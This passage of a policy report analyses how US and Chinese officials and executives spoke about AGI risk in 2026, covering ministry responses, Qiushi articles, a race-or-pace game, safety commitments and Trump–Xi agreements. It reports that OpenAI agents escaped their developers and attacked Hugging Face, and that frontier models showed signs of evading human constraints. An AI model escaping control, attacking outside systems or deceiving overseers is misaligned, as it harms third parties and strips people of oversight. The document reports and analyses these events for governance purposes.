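Under the rule on self-improvement, a person would have to approve each new version of the AI. Amodei's proposed waiting period would also require human involvement between one model and the next. But Fang didn't set a minimum time, so a company could approve an upgrade in an afternoon and still comply. His rules also require checking whether an AI has changed its goals, which is among the hardest unsolved problems in AI safety.

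### What the ministries objected to

In the foreign ministry's answer on 14 September, the spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Guo wanted all parties to work together on AI.

It isn't clear which fears Guo meant. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) presents the remark as China's reply to American talk of AI destroying humanity. *Global Times* gave two accounts of it within two days. Qi called it a response to the "slow down" narrative, but *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Guo was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security.

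The question about a Chinese lead fits the mention of "confrontation and vicious competition" better. Guo was probably complaining at least as much about fear of China as about fear of AI. If so, his remark is poor evidence that the Chinese government thought the danger from AI itself was exaggerated.

The commerce ministry was harsher, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan pointed out that the ministry was treating a chief executive's personal blog post as White House policy. The day before, President Trump had played down the call for a slowdown. But the ministry had some reason to connect Amodei with Washington, because the US government already restricted chip sales to China and he wanted tighter limits.

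### The argument that slowing down protects the leaders

*Global Times* then set out a fuller case, based on what American companies were doing while their heads talked about slowing down.

Its reporters began with Anthropic's listing. Reuters had reported that the company hoped to raise $100 billion at a valuation of around $2 trillion, and Amodei's essay appeared the day after those plans became public. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, suggested that talk of a slowdown would let Anthropic present weaker revenue growth as "responsible leadership".

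They also listed the computing power Anthropic had agreed to buy. It had contracts worth $35 billion with Lambda and $45 billion with Nscale, and had promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years. These total at least $180 billion, not counting payments to SpaceX of about $1.25 billion a month. Global Times argued that a company that believed in slowing down would behave differently. OpenAI had also released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, days before Altman endorsed the slowdown.

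Liu Dian of Fudan University explained how regulation could help the leading companies. Large companies can afford safety tests and outside audits more easily than small ones, so the rules would slow challengers more than leaders. *Global Times* could also quote David Sacks, who had accused Amodei in September as well as in November of seeking regulatory capture.

The last part of the case concerns chips. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan cites, pointed out that Amodei admitted he would eventually need China's cooperation, but that in the same essay he asked Washington to restrict China's chips and openly hoped to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, who works at Xue Lan's institute, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

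### Does the argument hold up?

The listing is weak evidence for Zhang's theory. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction four days before the essay, which explains the timing at least as well. The theory also works only if investors welcome slower growth as long as the company calls it responsible. Most companies about to sell shares avoid suggesting that their next product may be late. Altman postponed OpenAI's listing.

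The computing contracts are also compatible with a slowdown. Anthropic needs computing power to run its existing models for customers as well as to train new ones, so it could slow its training and still run short. But the contracts commit it to enormous payments for years. Those payments would make a long slowdown more painful, which is a reason to doubt how far Anthropic would take one.

Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi in September, "No company will actually slow down." But on 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Faisal, the company wanted time to protect its models from theft, clean up the data it uses for reinforcement learning and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems. Altman said OpenAI had slowed down too, "at a real competitive cost".

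Six weeks is a modest delay, and some of this work helps the business anyway. Better security stops competitors from stealing a model, and cleaner data may make the next one better. Even so, Anthropic accepted the delay without any assurance that its rivals would wait. It had also gone public on 19 November, before Amodei disclosed the delay. Ma's prediction was wrong, at least as an absolute claim.

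The delay doesn't show whether a law would protect Anthropic. A company that waits voluntarily falls behind its competitors, but if every American lab has to wait, their ranking may not change. Liu's point about costs could apply to a smaller American company trying to reach the frontier.

It doesn't work against Chinese companies, however. If only American labs slowed down, Zhipu and Moonshot would gain on them, which is why some American critics had called Amodei's plan a gift to China. The chip controls, not the slowdown, would protect Anthropic from Chinese competition. Amodei had wanted those controls for years, including in 2025, when he wasn't asking anyone to slow down. So *Global Times* argues convincingly that the controls serve Anthropic's interests, but not that the safety warnings were a cover for them.

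Its experts weakened their case further by applying it to opposite positions. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed any moratorium because the United States might lose its edge over China, and the experts told Qi that Johnson and Amodei were both trying to contain China. Both men did justify their positions by pointing to China. But if the experts count both support for a slowdown and opposition to one as evidence of containment, it's hard to think of an American position they wouldn't count.

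They also described China's position differently from Xu. Ma thought American companies had become nervous because Chinese models were improving so fast, whereas Xu thought China's models were still too weak for a slowdown to make sense. They could both be partly right, since Chinese labs may be behind but close enough to threaten American companies' profits. But Xu's argument for delaying a slowdown is weaker if the Chinese labs are that close.

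*Global Times* contrasted American barriers with China's open models, which made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads, according to a report from the spring. Chinese officials were less committed to openness than this contrast suggests. *China's Mythos Moment*, from ChinaTalk, cites a July Reuters report that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models.

### State media had carried warnings already

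Chinese state media had been publishing talk of runaway AI all year, though the September replies alone might suggest that Chinese officials regarded it as an American trick. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview headlined "Better slow than sorry", in which Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued for putting safety first. A commentator from the Party newspaper *People's Daily* asked the questions, and China Daily's editors added that the views were not necessarily theirs.

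In July, Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that countries must make sure AI "always remains under human control". He also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans. ChinaTalk interpreted the speech as putting technical AI safety at the top of the policy agenda. Xi's phrase is a useful baseline for later statements because it expresses the goal of human control without describing what would happen if people lost it.

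A week later the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published Zhong Yan's (2026) *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, which discusses OpenAI's escaped agents. The article compares them to a student who climbs out of an exam and searches the teacher's office for the answers. It also explains the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips because nobody gave it any other goal. Zhong Yan concludes that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk, but that nobody should refuse to develop AI because of it.

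Zhong Yan also blamed the United States for the accident, saying it had left AI to the market and paid too little attention to safety. Two months later, when American executives asked for more attention to safety, *Global Times* accused them of using safety as a weapon. The two complaints are consistent only if the main concern is who writes the rules.

### What worries the security minister

On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in the magazine *China Cyberspace*. Amodei's essay had appeared only the day before, so Chen almost certainly wrote his before he could have read it. Chen's essay is therefore a better guide to the ministry's own priorities than a reply would have been.

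Chen worried most that people would use AI to damage social stability through deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare", meaning attempts to manipulate what a population believes. His second concern was cyberattacks that make it easier to collect sensitive and personal information. The Straits Times noted that he didn't mention human extinction. Puel reads the essay as a sign that the Party worries most about losing its hold on politics.

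This order is unsurprising from the head of an intelligence service, whose job is to protect the state from spies and unrest. An American intelligence chief might also put foreign propaganda ahead of rogue superintelligence. Chen's essay shows that extinction was not a priority for his ministry in September, but it doesn't show what the rest of the leadership thought.

### One sentence in *Qiushi*

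Two months later, on 16 November, *Qiushi* itself published a much stronger warning in an article on global governance, Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026). Its list of AI's dangers starts with faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on cities' water and power systems, and weapons that choose their own targets. Qing Yuan called it even more alarming that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", the article continues, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival.

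The danger Qing Yuan described is very close to the one in the statement American executives signed in 2023. Zhong Yan had also mentioned a threat to human survival in July, but only on the website and as Elon Musk's opinion. In November Qing Yuan made the claim directly, in the printed journal.

According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the language in *Qiushi* the strongest on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The Party uses *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to its own officials, so the journal's editors are unlikely to have published a sentence about human survival by accident.

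One reason for caution, as jacquesthibs points out, is that the article can be read as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. Another is that the phrase for "intelligence explosion", zhineng baofa (智能爆发), is ambiguous. Some Chinese readers take it to mean a "burst" of intelligence, which could mean rapid progress in general rather than an AI that keeps improving itself. The ambiguity matters less because Qing Yuan had already written that advanced agents show signs of continuous self-evolution, and the threat to human survival doesn't depend on how the phrase is translated.

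A better reason for doubt is that Qing Yuan gave human survival one sentence in a long article. Much of the article is about slow international negotiations and poor countries' lack of computing power. Qing Yuan also blamed "certain countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs, much as the ministries had done in September.

On 27 November the journal's website republished most of the argument in two shorter pieces. *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* covers the dangers and repeats the sentence about human survival word for word. The editors evidently didn't regret the sentence, but its reappearance doesn't show that they wanted to emphasise it, because they reused that whole part of the original article.

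The companion piece, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系*, proposes remedies, including safety red lines, emergency plans and keeping AI under human control. It also calls for room for companies to experiment and for each country's right to choose how it regulates AI. It suggests that countries that distrust each other start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. These would be sensible ways to build trust, but they have little to do with the danger that Qing Yuan found most alarming.

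The same piece says that technology keeps advancing faster than governance, as Amodei did. But where Amodei wanted to slow the technology down, *Qiushi*'s writers wanted to speed governance up, with better tools for finding risks, tracing security flaws and detecting fakes. Their approach would not hold back development, but it works only if the tools improve at least as fast as the models, and they gave no reason to expect that.

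### Officials have moved further than executives

Chinese official language about AI's dangers changed more in 2026 than the companies' language did. In July Xi called for human control of AI without saying what could go wrong, but by November the Party's journal was describing a threat to human survival. No head of a leading Chinese AI company said anything as strong that autumn. Xu said Chinese companies didn't yet feel the risk, and Tang warned about oversight but also promised to pursue self-improving AI.

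The companies' strongest language comes from the two statements that Zhang Peng signed in 2024 and 2025. Since then Zhipu has raised money partly to build models that help train their successors. An executive may find it harder to repeat such a warning once his company is building what he warned about, though Amodei and Altman have kept giving such warnings.

Officials also risk less than executives do by warning that AI may escape human control. The warning supports the case for state supervision, which the Party favours anyway, whereas an executive who gives it invites the state to supervise his own product. It was therefore less risky for *Qiushi* to publish its sentence than it would have been for Liang or Wu to say the same thing.

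Neither group has moved towards a slowdown. Gao made his remark about development sixteen days after *Qiushi* published its warning, so a government adviser could still comfortably put growth first.

In the United States, executives talked about extinction and asked for limits, while the president played down their calls. In China, the ruling party's journal raised the threat to human survival, and the people building the models mostly kept quiet.

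## Does similar talk make shared risk norms more likely?

Two rivals share a risk norm when each expects the other to follow some rule about dangerous AI, whether or not a law requires it. The rule could be to warn each other about escaped AI agents, for example, or to keep AI out of the decision to fire a nuclear missile. Chinese and American AI leaders talked about AGI in more similar terms in 2026 than in 2023, but it isn't obvious that this makes such norms more likely.

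### Three answers

One answer is that rivals must be able to name a danger before they can agree to avoid it. In June 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would worsen the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through the other's defences. Kosygin angrily rejected this because he thought defending one's people was plainly moral. American and Soviet scientists kept discussing the idea at private meetings, and in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty strictly limiting missile defences.

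Some people hope for something similar with AI. RealClearWire's opinion article *The AI Deal of the Century?* (July 2025) said that Donald Trump's most consequential opportunity was a deal with China to prevent a race to dangerous superintelligence. A year later, Xi Jinping called for "human wisdom and international consensus" to guide AI, according to *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026).

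An article for Australia's Lowy Institute argues that Western governments present AI mainly as a risk, while China's 2017 plan presented it as a national mission. That contrast is a reason to doubt that the vocabulary is shared, but it had faded by 2026. Chen and Gu point out that Chinese policy now also calls for risk monitoring, early warnings and emergency response.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument that shared beliefs would make things worse. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to nuclear weapons. He thought China could compete once its leaders "wake up" to AGI. If he is right, it is a bad sign when a Chinese executive starts talking like Sam Altman, because a company that used to compete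 for customers is now competing for military dominance. Aschenbrenner also thought a close race would be the most dangerous kind, because neither side could spare time for safety.

This belief affects policy. The report *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) connects the idea of an "unmatched strategic advantage" with calls for the US government to start a Manhattan Project for AI. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that the case for strict chip controls depends on whether superintelligence is close. The article judged that AI progress had plateaued, which the models of 2026 have disproved. But by the same reasoning, the closer people think superintelligence is, the less willing they will be to sell a rival the chips to build it.

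Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that a country that expects to lose such a race might consider preventive action, "up to and including outright war". MAIM stands for mutual assured AI malfunction, a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had taken out the "AI War" advertisement two months earlier. They hoped that each country's ability to sabotage the other's AI projects would deter both from seeking dominance. So even believing in such a race might lead to restraint, but only if each side fears the other enough and neither miscalculates.

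In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander agrees with Aschenbrenner that the more important AI is, the more it matters who gets it first. But he thinks safety rules have such a small effect on the race that it's unclear whether they help or hurt. That may be true of testing and paperwork, but it can't be true of a deliberate slowdown lasting a year or two, which Dario Amodei later wanted.

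A third group thinks that rivals can agree on conduct without agreeing on much else. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Zeng Yi and three colleagues argued in 2020 that countries can sometimes settle practical questions about AI even when they disagree about values. During the Cold War, for example, the American and Soviet navies agreed in 1972 to signal their manoeuvres and not to simulate attacks on each other's ships. They still disagreed about communism, but both wanted to avoid starting a war by accident.

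### A game in which each side races or paces

These answers conflict less than they seem to, because people can share several different beliefs about AI. A small game helps to separate these beliefs. The game and its payoffs were invented for this report.

Suppose again that Ann runs an American AI company and Bo runs a Chinese one. Each decides whether to race or pace without seeing the other's choice.

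- If both pace, each gets 6.
- If one races and the other paces, the racer gets 8 and the pacer gets 0.
- If both race, each gets 3.
- If anyone races, there is a chance *p* of a disaster that costs each of them 20. On average, this takes 20*p* off both scores.

Ann's average scores are therefore as follows, and Bo's are the mirror image.

| | Bo paces | Bo races |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann paces** | 6 | 0 − 20*p* |
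| **Ann races** | 8 − 20*p* | 3 − 20*p* |

If Ann expects Bo to race, she should race too. The disaster can happen whatever she does, and racing gets her 3 more points.

If she expects Bo to pace, she compares 8 − 20*p* with 6, so racing is better when *p* is below 0.1. Below that level, racing is better for her whatever Bo does. Bo reasons the same way, so they both race, although both would do better if they both paced. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios saw in the American labs' position.

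Mutual pacing becomes stable when *p* is above 0.1. At *p* = 0.2, for example, each of them loses 4 points on average if either races. Ann gets 6 points if both pace, and would get only 4 by breaking away.

Mutual racing is also stable. If both are racing, each gets −1, and whoever slows down alone gets −4, so Ann and Bo can both go on racing even if they both believe the race is a terrible idea.

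To stop racing, Ann needs to be fairly confident that Bo will pace. Pacing instead of racing gains her 20*p* − 2 points if he paces and loses her 3 points if he races, so it is worth the risk if she thinks the chance that he will pace is at least 3 ÷ (1 + 20*p*). She needs less confidence in him the more dangerous she thinks the race is. When *p* is 0.2, she needs to be 60% sure that he will pace, and when *p* is 0.5, she needs to be only 27% sure.

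Suppose Ann thinks *p* is 0.2 and Bo thinks it is 0.05. By Bo's estimate, he gets 7 if he races alone and 6 if they both pace, so he races whatever Ann does. If Ann knows this, she can pace alone and get −4 or race and get −1, so she races too. Her greater concern about the danger doesn't prevent the race because Bo doesn't share it.

This supports the people who want a shared vocabulary, but shared words aren't enough. Bo also has to believe that the danger is high, and Ann has to know that he believes it. If he is privately worried but says nothing in public, as most heads of Chinese AI labs did in the autumn of 2026, she can't tell that he is worried.

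Leaders may also misstate how dangerous they think AGI is. If Bo thinks *p* is 0.05 and can frighten Ann into pacing while he races, he gets 7 instead of the 2 he would get if they both raced. He therefore has a reason to exaggerate the danger, and Ann has a reason to discount what he says. *Global Times* suspected Amodei of a similar tactic.

Aschenbrenner's worry is about a different payoff, the lone racer's 8. Suppose Ann and Bo both come to believe that the winner will dominate the world, which raises that payoff to 16. Mutual pacing is then stable only if *p* is above 0.5, so they would have to think disaster was more likely than not. If the payoff is 26 or more, no level of danger is enough to make pacing stable. So it matters a great deal whether American and Chinese leaders come to share a belief in the danger or in the prize, and the term "superintelligence" brings both to mind.

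The game leaves out several things that matter in practice.

- **Verification.** Ann can't easily see what Bo is training. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but two data centres look the same from above whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions.
- **Unequal starting positions.** If Bo is behind, pacing might preserve Ann's lead. Suppose mutual pacing is worth only 4 to him. He will then race unless he thinks *p* is above 0.2, twice the level that would persuade Ann. Eric Xu's view that China should catch up first fits this version better than the equal one.
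- **Repetition.** Rivals usually meet again. When *p* is 0.05, racing alone gains Bo 1 point once, but if Ann then races in every later round, he loses 4 points each time. He might therefore pace even though he thinks the danger is small, provided that she can see what he does. Someone who expects a decisive superintelligence may think there won't be a later round.
- **Other players.** Even if Ann and Bo both pace, Mark Zuckerberg might not.

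### What the companies promised

In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, Zhipu made the most specific safety promise of any large Chinese developer. It was one of sixteen companies, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, that defined the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the model's risks below that level.

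Zhipu's case is the best evidence for the value of shared talk, because Zhang Peng had signed the Beijing statement on red lines only two months earlier. But as of December 2025, none of the leading Chinese developers had published a safety policy of this kind, so Zhipu missed its deadline by at least ten months. Most of the large American signatories published theirs by the Paris summit or soon afterwards.

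In the Chinese industry commitments of December 2024, seventeen companies promised to set up safety teams and test their models, but set no level of danger at which they would stop. More companies signed than had signed in Seoul, perhaps because they had to promise less.

The closest Chinese document to an American safety policy is the framework that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, AI that deceives people and AI that copies itself. For each danger, the laboratory set a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for risk it would not tolerate. If a model crosses a red line, its developer should suspend development or deployment. But the laboratory doesn't compete with DeepSeek or Alibaba to build the best models, so it gives up less by promising to stop.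 The framework shows that a Chinese institution can write such a promise, but no commercial lab has yet tested how much it would give up by making one.

In late 2025, DeepSeek released V3.2, a model anyone can download, without documenting any safety testing. DeepSeek may have run tests and not published the results, but a rival can't rely on precautions it doesn't know about.

Chinese labs kept releasing powerful models in 2026. Chen and Gu describe Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, as the world's largest open model. They also describe a safety report for which researchers at Dongbi Tech Data and a Shanghai university asked 38 Chinese and foreign models 313 high-risk science questions. Outside tests like these can expose a dangerous model, but they don't oblige its developer to act. Nobody can recall an open model after its release, so any promise to withhold dangerous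 models has to take effect before then.

Chinese officials had named many of the same dangers as American labs. In 2025 they listed AI security incidents in the national emergency plan alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The country's cybersecurity standards committee named weapons of mass destruction and AI that replicates itself among its concerns. Regulators already make companies test chatbots for 31 kinds of forbidden content, and could presumably make them test for help with biological weapons too. But officials had not decided to make the leading developers test for these dangers.

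On the American side, Anthropic weakened its safety commitments even as it warned more strongly about AI. In its 2023 safety policy, the company committed to pausing training if its models became too dangerous for its existing precautions. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Seven months later, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down.

Ann would do the same. When *p* is above 0.1, she can sincerely want everyone to pace and still refuse to do it alone, so this need not be hypocrisy. Anthropic later delayed its next model by six weeks without waiting for anyone else, so it still slowed down a little after dropping the promise. But a promise does more than a voluntary delay because rivals can plan around it. Dropping it left Chinese labs with one less reason to expect American restraint.

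American companies' safety commitments are also less voluntary than they were in 2024. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, and Chinese developers face no equivalent requirement. The rules for developers in the two countries have therefore diverged, even though their executives sounded more alike in 2026.

### What the governments agreed

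American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, without agreeing on anything specific. On 16 November that year, at a meeting in Peru, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

Xi and Biden didn't need a common view of AGI to make that statement. A general who thinks AI is overrated has as much reason to keep it away from nuclear weapons as one who expects superintelligence by 2027. The statement therefore fits the view that norms can form without shared beliefs, but it required very little of either country. Neither had to slow its AI research, neither had announced any wish to automate a nuclear launch, and the statement includes no way to check compliance.

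The next agreement came in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington. Just before the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that China's commerce ministry called these talks the countries' first dialogue on AI, which overlooks the earlier talks in Geneva.

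In public, Trump and Xi described their positions very differently. On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Department of Justice. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that AI had to remain "always under human control". Xi had used almost the same words in Shanghai in July, so he may not have been echoing the previous day's speakers at the UN Security Council, as Roytburg thought.

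The two governments then published separate lists of what they had agreed. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for "SI incidents", as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported. The White House also said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" but doesn't mention an agreement on the term.

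The channel for "SI incidents" is an unusual test of whether shared vocabulary matters. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, and he uses the term for AI in general. Altman and Eddie Wu use it for AI far beyond human ability. If an official read "SI incident" in their sense, the channel would not yet apply to anything. Presumably both governments know that it covers ordinary AI, in which case they agreed on a channel without agreeing on a term for what it covers.

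Washington and Beijing also haven't publicly agreed on what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which events would be serious enough or what each side would have to report. For example, OpenAI's escaped agents in July hadn't attacked Chinese computers, but similar agents could. Washington would have had to tell Beijing about them only if the definition of an incident included that kind of risk.

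American officials also limited what the talks could lead to. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China's own account focused on people using AI badly. Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent AI's "misuse and abuse" (Stan 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Misuse is a different problem from an AI escaping its developers, which could happen without anyone misusing it.

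Wider diplomacy also showed that people can support "human control" of AI and still disagree about what it requires, including whether open models strengthen or weaken it. At the Security Council, Amodei proposed starting with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then adding ways to verify them and a global alert system. Pakistan's representative also wanted human control, but warned that safety measures must not become a way of denying technology to poorer countries. In July, Pakistan had helped found a Chinese-led AI cooperation organisation with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the council that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company, the safeguards on closed American models had prevented his staff from using them for defence. They used an open Chinese model instead.

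### "Minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, at a summit of Asia-Pacific countries in Shenzhen. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had also discussed superintelligence, but he didn't define it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at the same summit Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

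The most specific result came from Bessent in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described an agreement that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence he said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". These rules differ, since a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself would break the first but might be allowed under the second.

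Neither government put the agreement in a written statement after the talks or explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement covers far more than the 2024 nuclear statement, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Both governments wrote down the same narrow rule in 2024, whereas the 2026 agreement was described by the US treasury secretary, in two different ways.

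Bessent insisted the agreement had nothing to do with competition, but he also said American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad. The administration had loosened restrictions on chip sales in December 2025, before Trump adopted the term "super intelligence". If Aschenbrenner is right, grander language should come with tighter controls, as it did here. But the administration was also dealing with spying allegations connected with Nvidia, which could also explain the tighter controls.

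### Which came first, the talk or the commitments?

Companies made their commitments on AI risk before their talk about AGI converged. If similar talk led to shared norms, most of the commitments should have come afterward. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments eight months before DeepSeek released R1, and the Chinese industry commitments also came before the release, when most Chinese executives still talked about applications. The talk converged over the next two years, but American and Chinese developers made no new joint commitment on the scale of the one in Seoul.

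Zhang's signing of the red lines is the only clear case in which talk came shortly before a commitment. Even this case is a reason not to rely on that sequence, because Zhipu then failed to publish the framework it had promised.

The evidence from governments is more mixed. The nuclear statement came well before the Party's journal *Qiushi* warned of a threat to human survival. The channel for reporting incidents came after Xi and American executives had both spoken about keeping control of AI, which fits the view that a shared vocabulary helps. But it also came two months after OpenAI's agents escaped, and it looks more like a response to that incident than to a theory of superintelligence. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline for a similar reason in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. A real accident gives both sides a specific event to respond to, even if they describe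 it differently.

There are too few of these agreements for their timing to prove much, but their content is more informative. A country can keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, or call the other side after an accident, without falling behind. The two countries don't need a shared theory of superintelligence for rules like these, because neither gains much by breaking them. A rule that limits how fast they develop AI is harder, since each could gain by breaking it. A shared belief that AI is dangerous would help with that kind of rule, while a shared belief that it offers a decisive prize would do the most harm there.

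By early December 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government had agreed to limit AI development, and neither officially backed Amodei's hope of bringing China under similar limits. Progress is still most likely on the incident channel, because officials could define an incident without settling any questions about AGI. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
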